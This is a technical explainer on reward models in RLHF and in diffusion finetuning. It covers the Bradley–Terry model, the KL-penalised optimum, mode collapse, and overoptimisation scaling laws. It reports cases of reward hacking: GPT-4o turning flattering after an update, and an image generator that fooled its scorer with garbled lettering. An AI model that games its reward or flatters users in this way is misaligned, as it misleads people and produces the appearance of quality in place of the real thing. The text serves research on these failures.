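# Reward hacking and mode collapse in optimising learned reward models

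## What are learned reward models, reward hacking and mode collapse?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response, either a written answer or a picture, and outputs a single number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, then use its scores to finetune a second model that generates responses. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it contributed greatly to ChatGPT's success. Developers now finetune image generators in much the same way.

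Two common problems with finetuning are reward hacking and mode collapse. In reward hacking, the score rises but the outputs don't get any better. In mode collapse, the outputs narrow until the model gives nearly the same one every time.

### From comparisons to a score

People find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have a single correct form that a model could copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a typical record of such a choice, which marks one answer as preferred and the other as rejected but scores neither. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such facts can change, and the annotator preferred this second answer.

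The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns such wins into scores. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so roughly 73 judges in 100 should pick A. A gap of 3 would raise that to about 95. Adding 10 to both scores does not change the probability, so the scale has no natural zero, and a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

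To build the network, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer on top that outputs one number. The training rule, set out in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice in each recorded comparison. In the example above, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a surprising choice changes the weights more. Reward models for images often start instead from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, and learn from people's choices between pictures. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, but the formula treats them as if they shared one scale of quality, so the fitted score blends these differences.

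### Finetuning against the score

The model to be improved has already learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers. A frozen copy of it serves as the reference model, and the copy being trained is called the policy. The policy repeatedly generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the best-known algorithm for this, also limits how far a single update can move the policy. Humans take no part in this loop. They compared an earlier set of responses, and the further the policy moves, the less its outputs resemble those responses.

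For that reason, training usually maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The algorithm estimates the divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log-probability the policy gives each one minus the log-probability the reference model gives it. If the policy gives a response a probability of 1 in 10 and the reference model gives it 1 in 1,000, the difference is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. With β at 0.1, this lowers the response's score by 0.46.

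The penalty is lopsided. It charges heavily for responses that the reference model would hardly ever give, while dropping a response that the reference model gave often costs nothing in itself; the charge falls wherever the freed probability lands. A policy that puts everything on one answer, to which the reference model gave a probability of 1 in 10, pays ln 10, or 2.3 nats. That is a modest price for giving up nine tenths of what it used to say. (The objective has an exact mathematical optimum, which reweights the reference model's own probabilities according to the reward.)

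Image generators fit the same scheme, though most are diffusion models, which work differently from language models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that training starts from a process that gradually turns real images into noise, and the network learns to reverse it. To make a picture, the model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step, so coarse structure appears first and fine detail later. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so the model defines a probability distribution over images, as a language model does over texts. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as a decision. Given the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, the model samples a slightly cleaner image, and it receives a reward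 only after the last step. Nobody can compute the exact probability of a finished image, but each step is a draw from a bell curve whose centre and width are known, so the probability of each step can be computed exactly, which is enough for policy-gradient training.

Most image reward models are differentiable, so developers can also pass the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps (reward backpropagation), which requires far fewer samples.

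### Two separate faults

Reward hacking means raising the learned reward in ways that leave true quality unchanged or lower it. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. A policy that hacks its reward may score well on new prompts too, as Lambert notes, because the learned reward is an inaccurate measure of quality.

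Lambert's text example is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. When a user wrote of feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model replied with admiration. Lambert attributes this to preference data, which can give too much weight to sounding supportive and too little to being accurate. In an image example, Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for drawing the right number of animals. A vision-language model (a network that describes pictures in words) described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. The generator ended up drawing eight turtles beneath the lettering "sixx ttutttas", and the garbled caption misled the scorer despite the wrong count. That scorer had not learned from human comparisons, but scorers that have can fail in a similar way. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment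 in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows an oily, over-rendered picture, made for a prompt that asked for minimalism, that a preference-trained reward model scored high and a human scored low.

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in which the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few of the good outputs it could give. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France has not collapsed, because the question has only one good answer. A request for a joke has many, yet *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) reports that when researchers repeatedly asked the chatbot for one, 25 jokes made up 917 of the 1,008 it told. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prompted an image model for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, using the same six random starts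 before and after reward finetuning. The original model varied the pose and the background, while the finetuned one scored high on its reward model but drew six nearly identical pictures.

Reward hacking and mode collapse can occur separately. A policy that writes many different answers, all flattering and false, is hacking the reward without collapsing. Mode collapse without reward hacking could mean answering every request for a joke with the same excellent joke. This is hard to notice because each output looks good on its own. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes training runs in which the reward improves, the KL divergence stabilises and every output scores well, while the loss of diversity is visible only across the whole set of outputs. The two faults often occur together, however. If one trick earns a high reward on every prompt, a policy that adopts it produces outputs that are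 both worse and more uniform.

Repetition also doesn't prove that reward training caused it. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) shows how several open models answered when asked for a metaphor involving time. "Time is a river" already appears in answers from versions that had only learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences.

### A dispute over words

Writers use these terms differently enough to make sound results look contradictory. In most work on language models, reward hacking means a fall in true quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as optimisation that shifts probability towards outputs with a higher proxy reward and a lower true one, and lists "reward gaming", "reward overoptimization" and "specification gaming" among its synonyms and related terms. Jena and colleagues use the same phrase for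 a model that produces only a very small subset of samples, which is a loss of variety, although they also mention over-saturated textures as a symptom. Chen and colleagues take a middle position by coining "preference mode collapse" and calling it a specific form of reward hacking.

Jena and colleagues offer a proof that reward hacking is inevitable. If training maximises only expected reward, and the model can represent any distribution, then all the probability ends up on the single highest-scoring image. The argument is correct and would hold even for a flawless reward, which is why they deny that deficient rewards are the cause. But as the term is used for language models, a flawless reward can't be hacked, because the score and the quality are the same thing. The proof shows that mode collapse is inevitable under those conditions, but not whether the remaining image is any good. Using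 "reward hacking" for lost quality and "mode collapse" for lost variety avoids this confusion.

### Measuring quality

Researchers can't measure true quality directly, so they need a substitute measure that isn't used in training. One is a gold reward, which comes from a second, preferably stronger, reward model that scores the same outputs without influencing the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with using this check to show that increasing an imperfect reward can eventually lower the gold reward.

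Reward hacking can be detected with fewer resources by optimising against one reward model and tracking the score on a second. Lambert recounts an experiment from 2022 that split a set of comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. A policy was then trained against the first model, and after about 150,000 training samples its gains no longer carried over to the second. Black and colleagues trained an image generator against one reward model and tracked its score on another that predicts aesthetic ratings. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 queries to the first model.

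A gold reward is still a network with its own biases. If it shares the training reward's bias toward long answers or glossy pictures, both scores will rise while people become less happy with the outputs. An aesthetic predictor also doesn't measure whether an image contains the four wolves its prompt asked for. Human judges who compare outputs without knowing which model made them remain the better test, but they are slow and expensive, so most studies use them sparingly.

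### Measuring variety

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability across possible outputs. To calculate it, researchers multiply each output's probability by the logarithm of that probability, add the results and reverse the sign. Four equally likely answers give 1.39 nats. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, entropy falls to 0.17. No one can list every possible essay, so researchers often measure the entropy of words instead. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) uses vocabulary entropy alongside a simpler figure, the share of output taken up by a model's ten most frequent words. On a test that asks for words as unrelated as possible, that share averaged 25.5%. Word counts can miss repeated ideas, since a model that endlessly rephrases one idea will look varied.

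Counting distinct answers comes closer to what people mean by variety, but the count depends on which answers are treated as the same. In the ChatGPT experiment, removing exact duplicates from the 1,008 jokes left 348. Then removing opening phrases and formatting left 128, and merging different wordings of the same pun produced the list of 25. Software can do this merging by grouping answers that share a meaning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a result of this type in which, after preference training, all the answers to a question fell into one group for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. A user asking a factual question may want this consistency.

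Whether repetition is visible also depends on the size of the sample. A person who asks for three poems may see none, but *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) analysed about 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found heavy reuse of stock words, openings and rhymes in the aggregate. There was still a good deal of diversity among the rarer poems.

Embedding distance is the third common measure. A separate network converts each output into a list of numbers, placing similar outputs close together, and the score is the average distance between pairs. It works for both text and images, and it needs a sensible baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models have become strikingly alike, with the river metaphor as a leading example. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that it compared answers to one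 prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Answers to the same question lie close together simply because they share a subject. When they labelled what each metaphor compared time to, the responses did not fall into the two clusters that the earlier paper described. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the sameness is real. A safer baseline for the effect of finetuning is the average distance between the reference model's own outputs on the same prompts.

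The usual diversity scores for image models measure how far generated pictures lie from a collection of real ones, so they also penalise a model for changing its style, which may be the purpose of the finetuning. Jena and colleagues therefore built a distance that ignores an overall shift and compares only how widely the two sets of images spread. Each prompt in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, DivGenBench, specifies a particular face, style, layout or lighting to test whether the model can still produce it.

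## What would a perfect optimiser of the objective produce?

Real training doesn't fully maximise its objective, because the algorithm uses only a sample of outputs, training stops early, and the network can't represent every distribution. Suppose an optimiser found the exact maximum for every prompt. A better algorithm can't restore variety that this maximum lacks, and further training will make bad outputs more likely if the maximum favours them.

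Suppose a user asks for a joke and the reference model gives one of only three, A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. The reward model scores A and B at 1.0 and C at 1.2. C's lead is slight, because by the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 0.2 means that about 55 judges in 100 would pick C over A.

### Maximising the reward alone

Without a KL penalty, the objective is the average reward. The reference model averages 1.02, and each percentage point of probability moved from A or B to C adds 0.002. The average peaks at 1.2, when the policy tells only C.

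Jena and colleagues prove the general case as a lemma. They add a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities p(y) of all outputs y sum to 1, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

Σ p(y) (r(y) − λ) + λ

Any probability on an output whose reward r(y) is below λ lowers the sum, so the optimum puts none there. If r(y) were above λ for some output, adding probability there would raise the sum without limit, which the constraint forbids. So λ must equal the highest reward, and only outputs with that reward have any probability. The proof assumes nothing about the algorithm or the kind of reward. It also explains why dropout failed as a remedy when developers of image generators tried it. Dropout switches off a random part of the reward model at each evaluation, but the average over those random choices is still a fixed reward function with its own highest-scoring outputs.

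Ties for the top score weaken the lemma. If C also scored 1.0, a policy that told only A and a policy that told all three jokes equally often would earn the same average reward, and both would be optimal. Jena and colleagues acknowledge that any mix of the top-scoring outputs is optimal, and they assume that there are no such ties. That assumption is reasonable for a learned reward model, whose scores are real numbers and seldom match exactly, but poor for mathematics and coding tasks, where developers often give 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one.

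The lemma predicts a loss of variety, not of quality, since even a flawless reward leads to the same optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had already described this optimum, including the case of ties, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They concede that for translation or summarisation, a user may need only the single best output. But they argue that a full distribution is still useful, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because methods that compare several samples often beat the single most likely output.

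### Adding the KL penalty

With the penalty, the objective for one prompt is

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / p_ref(y) )

where p_ref is the reference model's distribution. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, derive its maximum for image generators, and the steps are the same for text. First, take −β outside and gather everything under one logarithm:

J(p) = −β Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / [p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

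This would be a KL divergence between the policy and the weights in square brackets, except that those weights don't sum to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore maximised only at p = p*, the ideal target.

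Subtracting a constant from the rewards of all three jokes doesn't change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels in Z, so we can count A and B as 0 and C as 0.2. At β = 0.1 the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 × e², or 0.74. They sum to 1.64, and dividing by that gives probabilities of 0.37, 0.18 and 0.45. With the original rewards, this policy has an average reward of 1.09 and a penalty of 0.04, for a total of 1.05. The reference model totals 1.02. A policy that produced only C would have a reward of 1.2 and a penalty of 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, for a total of 0.97, which is worse than no finetuning.

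| β | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 2.30 |

As β shrinks towards zero, the ideal target approaches the lemma's optimum, which puts all probability on a single output. Liu and colleagues prove this for the case where one output scores higher than all others and the reference model gives that output nonzero probability.

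The entropy column shows that at β = 0.1 the ideal target is more varied than the reference model, because the extra reward went to a joke that the reference model seldom told. C crowds out the others only when the penalty is weaker. So the formula alone doesn't imply a loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that whether the ideal target is more concentrated than people's own answers depends on the reward, the reference model and the human answers.

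*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that the same distribution also has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model among all policies reaching a given average reward. To average a reward of 1.09, a policy has to tell C 45% of the time. It could split the other 55% between A and B in any way, but only the original two-to-one split gives a divergence as low as 0.41 nats.

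### What decides the shape of the target

The fullest account of this shape is by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Their main tool is the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs, in which Z cancels:

ln( p*(y₁) / p*(y₂) ) = ln( p_ref(y₁) / p_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

The formula compares any two outputs without reference to the rest.

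If the reference model gives two outputs equal probability, the first term is zero, and the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy is the exponential of the reward gap divided by β. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate this for a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. The output with the higher reward becomes e¹⁰⁰ times likelier than the other, or more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times. A reward model that scores two answers almost equally therefore leads to a policy that would in practice never give the lower-scoring one.

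Suppose 55 judges prefer joke C to A and 45 prefer A. At β = 1 the target multiplies C's odds against A by 55/45, or about 1.2, which matches the judges' own odds. At β = 0.1 the factor is 7.4, and at β = 0.01 it is about 485 million. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, raise this concern for cases where people disagree about values, since a slight majority among annotators can become a strong preference for the majority's view. When they finetuned models towards one side of cultural-value questions, a weaker penalty also left the models less able to take the other side when instructed to.

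Only the quotient of the reward and β enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the target as halving β. Readers can therefore infer little from β = 0.05 about how concentrated the target is unless the paper also reports how far apart the rewards are.

When two outputs have equal rewards, the second term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model, for any β. A is therefore twice as likely as B in every row of the table, as it is in the reference model, even in the last row, where A's probability is about 1 in 81 million and B's is half that. This determines how probability is divided among tied outputs, which the lemma left open. If A and B scored 1 and C scored 0, a very small β would give a target of two thirds A, one third B and no C, which is the reference model restricted to the highest-scoring outputs.

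On tasks with right and wrong answers, all correct solutions earn the same reward, so a perfect optimiser keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model. A correct solution that was rare compared with another stays just as rare compared with it. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a form of collapse when the reference probabilities are far apart. But because the ratio doesn't change, the ideal target can't be the reason if a trained model drops B entirely while A and B earn the same reward.

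Most pairs of outputs differ in both reward and reference probability. They become equally likely when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β ( ln p_ref(y₁) − ln p_ref(y₂) )

A is six times as likely as C in the reference model, and ln 6 is 1.79, so A and C swap rank at β = 0.2/1.79, or about 0.11. C overtakes B at a higher β, about 0.18. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. The formula predicted a swap at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. They later base a training algorithm on this condition.

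The condition also shows that β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset an answer's rarity. An answer that starts out a thousand times rarer than another has a log-probability 6.9 nats lower. To become equally likely, it needs 0.69 more reward at β = 0.1 but only 0.0069 more at β = 0.001.

Some developers add an entropy bonus to encourage variety, but it changes the target less than one might expect. With a bonus of weight η, the target becomes proportional to p_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(r(y)/(β+η)). The bonus flattens the reference probabilities and weakens the effect of the reward, but the target still depends exponentially on the reward. With β and η both at 0.1, the jokes get probabilities of 0.36, 0.25 and 0.39, so A is now only 1.4 times as likely as B. Without a KL penalty, a small entropy bonus concentrates the target as sharply as a small β does.

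The same formula gives every output that the reference model can produce a probability above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty therefore prevents mode collapse. But that probability can be negligible in practice. At β = 0.01, joke A has 1 chance in 81 million, so a user who asked for a joke every second would wait about two and a half years on average to see it.

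### When the extra reward is a mistake

The results so far hold whether or not C deserves its higher score. Suppose the three jokes are equally good and the extra 0.2 is an error of the reward model. As β falls from 1 to 0.01, the average learned reward rises from 1.02 to 1.20 while true quality stays the same, which is reward hacking. Two of the three jokes also disappear, which is mode collapse. In this example, both result from the same shift of probability towards C.

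If C is actually worse than the others, quality falls too. If C has a true value of 0.5 and A and B each have 1.0, the reference model's average true value is 0.95. The ideal target's average is 0.77 at β = 0.1 and 0.50 at β = 0.01, while its learned reward rises as β falls.

The exponential applies to the reward model's errors as well as to real differences in quality. Overrating an output by 0.05 multiplies its odds by 1.6 at β = 0.1 and by 148 at β = 0.01. A reward model that is accurate enough at one β can therefore be far too inaccurate at a smaller one.

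An error in the reward model reduces variety less when many outputs share it. If the reward model overrates every flattering answer by the same amount, those answers keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model, and the ideal target puts much of its probability on many kinds of flattery.

### The target as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues did much to develop the view that reward finetuning moves a model towards a distribution instead of searching for the best output. They interpret the formula for the ideal target as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the ideal target as the posterior.

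Their example is a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the ideal target is exactly the reference model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. If two replies were equally likely at first, but one has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and the other has a 30% chance, the first becomes three times as likely as the second.

Other values of β raise the evidence to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, one piece of evidence counts as if it had arrived ten times independently, and at β = 0.001, a thousand times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly says that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while with no penalty the observation counts as absolute truth. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls the result a generalised Bayes update and traces the structure to older work that treated control problems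 as inference.

Korbak and colleagues concluded that the KL penalty avoids collapse and explains how finetuned models stay fluent and diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula to argue that the objective is designed to collapse. Both can be right because they have different values of β in mind. A Bayesian who updates once on weak evidence keeps most of the prior's variety, but using a very small β is like counting that evidence a thousand times, which loses much of that variety. The Bayesian reading justifies the form of the target, but not a very small β.

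Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing the target from approximating it, so a finetuned model can go wrong because the target is poor or because the model approximates it poorly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* applies this distinction to the chance that two sampled answers are identical. A model's excess over people on this measure is the sum of its excess over the ideal target and the ideal target's excess over people. More data and better optimisation can shrink the first part, but reducing the second requires changing the reward, the reference model or the penalty.

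### Why "reverse KL seeks modes" misleads

A common explanation for mode collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty is a reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own outputs. A forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs instead, so the penalty is large when the policy drops outputs that the reference model often produces. Lambert gives the textbook account, in which reverse KL tends to seek one mode, or peak, of a distribution and forward KL tends to cover them all. Many developers have inferred that a forward-KL penalty would preserve variety.

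The textbook contrast between reverse and forward KL comes from fitting a simple curve to a complicated one. If the target has two peaks and the model can only be a single bell curve, minimising reverse KL puts the bell on one peak, and minimising forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast depends on the poor fit. A flexible enough model can match both peaks, and either divergence then reaches zero when the model equals the target. A perfect optimiser with an unrestricted policy therefore need not settle on a single mode. With a reverse-KL penalty at β = 0.1, it produces all three jokes.

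A second confusion is about which distribution the divergence is measured from. In the textbook, it is measured from the target, whereas in reward finetuning the penalty is measured from the reference model, and the target results from combining the penalty with the reward. With a reverse-KL penalty, maximising the whole objective is equivalent to minimising a reverse KL to the ideal target, as the derivation showed. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, maximising reward minus a forward-KL penalty is not equivalent to minimising a forward KL to any fixed target. The covering property of forward KL therefore doesn't carry over to reward finetuning.

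Its solution has a different form:

p_fwd(y) = β p_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

Λ is the only number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the jokes at β = 0.1, Λ is about 1.217, and A, B and C get probabilities of 0.28, 0.14 and 0.59. Forward KL, supposedly the covering penalty, therefore gives C more than the 0.45 it gets under reverse KL. A is still twice as likely as B, because jokes with equal rewards keep their reference ratio under this penalty too.

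With a very weak penalty, the order reverses. At β = 0.01, forward KL leaves A and B with 4.5% together, while reverse KL leaves them with about 1 part in 54 million. The slogan is therefore partly true, because under forward KL the probabilities of losing outputs shrink in proportion to β instead of exponentially, but they still approach zero as the penalty weakens. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove that the optimum concentrates on the winner under reverse KL, forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric compromise between the two) once the winner's lead is large enough relative to β. For forward KL, the total probability of all other outputs is at most β(1 − p_ref(winner)) divided by the lead.

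Forward KL also gives weaker protection against strange outputs than reverse KL. We can add a fourth answer D, a string of gibberish that the reference model produces once in a billion times and the reward model mistakenly scores at 1.3. At β = 0.1, the reverse-KL target gives D a probability of about 1 in 80 million, while the forward-KL solution gives it 60%. A forward-KL penalty discourages the policy from neglecting outputs that the reference model produces, but adds almost no penalty for producing outputs that the reference model almost never does. A rare output with an inflated score can therefore get most of the probability.

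Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, defend the opposite view with experiments. They trained models on mathematics and database queries and found that those trained with reverse KL, or with no penalty, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Switching to forward KL or Jensen–Shannon raised both the success rate on a single attempt and the chance of at least one success in many attempts. But their method applies the penalty and the reward to different problems. It trains only to stay close to the original model's stored answers on problems that model almost always solved, and uses only the reward on harder ones. Without a reward term, the optimum is the original distribution under any of these divergences. The results are therefore good evidence for rehearsing old answers, but they do not show whether a forward-KL penalty combined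 with a reward would preserve variety.

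## How does true quality change as the learned reward rises?

During reward finetuning, true quality usually rises at first, levels off and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising. The fall is called overoptimisation. The jokes in the previous section showed no early rise because the reward model's only preference, the extra score for C, was a mistake. A real reward model is right about many things, so early increases in its reward mostly reflect better outputs. Developers want to know how good the outputs can get and how far they can train before quality drops.

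### A reward model in place of people

Finding the peak with human judges takes many comparisons at many points in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a large reward model. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to written instructions, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They defined true quality as the gold score, so they could measure it as often as they liked.

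One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy's top-scoring response out of ten was "A sponge", with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. (Zero is the starting model's average on both scales.) Its top-scoring response out of a hundred was a description of a tornado, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. But the top-scoring response out of 30,000 had a high gold reward again. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

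### Best-of-n as a measuring tool

Gao and colleagues optimised the learned reward with PPO and with best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Best-of-n does not train the policy, so learning rates and unstable runs cannot affect the result, and n alone sets how strongly it selects for learned reward.

Best-of-n also takes little compute to measure because, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains, one set of samples can be used for every n. Suppose we have four responses and want the average result of best-of-2. Of the six possible pairs, best-of-2 picks the response with the highest learned reward in three, the second-highest in two, the third-highest in one and the lowest in none. Weighting their gold scores by 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0 gives the estimate, and other weights on the same four responses give best-of-3.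 A few thousand responses per prompt are enough to trace the full curve.

The KL divergence from the reference model has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula can be derived by describing each response by u, the fraction of the reference model's responses that score below it. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over winning responses, log n + (n−1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. This is 1.2 nats for best-of-8, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000.

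The derivation assumes that scores vary continuously, so that no single response has a noticeable share of the probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general the formula is only an upper bound. In the three-joke example, C has a reference probability of 0.1, so even a policy that always tells C is only 2.3 nats from the reference. Best-of-8 picks C 57% of the time and is 0.67 nats away, while the formula gives 1.20. At n = 1,000 the actual distance is 2.3 nats and the formula gives 5.9.

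Beirami and colleagues also show that the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely response. For n = 1,000, it stays below 0.1 nats if no response has a probability above 1 in 20 million. Answers of a paragraph or more will often meet that condition, but one-word answers won't. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to continuous outputs, such as images from diffusion models.

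Best-of-n can't move very far from the original model, because its KL divergence from that model grows only with the logarithm of n. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically take reinforcement learning to around 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses per prompt to get that far.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. Bai, Jones and colleagues had already noticed in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that the learned reward rises roughly linearly with d. They reasoned that a small change in the policy changes its average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Reward should therefore grow with the square root of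 KL, at least while the policy is close to where it started.

The gold reward starts out in the same way and then bends downwards. With R as the gain over the starting model, the curves that fitted best were:

- best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b ln d)

The coefficient a sets the initial rate of improvement and b sets how strongly the curve bends, with different values for each method. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. At 25 nats, four times the peak's KL, the policy is no better than the model it started from. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls more gently, so the gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where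 its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial and error, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but the best-of-n formula predicted new results well. They settled on it using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also asked what kind of error in the learned reward could make true quality fall as the score rises. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, only part of each gain in score would be real, and that part would be half if the noise and the true reward had equal variances. Outputs would be worse than their scores suggest, but quality would never fall. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as heavy-tailed errors or a reward model that fails on unfamiliar outputs. They expect that the second is mainly responsible.

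Reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial policy in KL than best-of-n does for the same improvement, and its true quality also starts to decline at a higher KL. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already reported this difference in KL using human judges. At the same average learned reward, PPO and best-of-n summaries were about equally good, but the PPO policy was further from its starting point. A KL limit that suits one method is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for the other. The curves of true quality for the two methods are much more similar when plotted against the learned reward instead of KL, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

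### Bigger reward models and more data

True quality peaked higher with larger proxies. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every size, and only *b* shrank as the proxy grew. Under reinforcement learning, true quality therefore rose equally well at first with proxies of all sizes, but kept rising for longer with the larger ones.

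More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training on the same 2,000 four times left it unchanged. Above the threshold, more data brought higher gold scores and less decline, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data.

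A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence that policy size has little effect on when quality peaks. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, however, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that a larger policy can peak sooner. They trained policies on creative writing against judges that write out their reasoning before choosing the better of two stories. The largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, peaked around step 130, while one half that size peaked around step 320.

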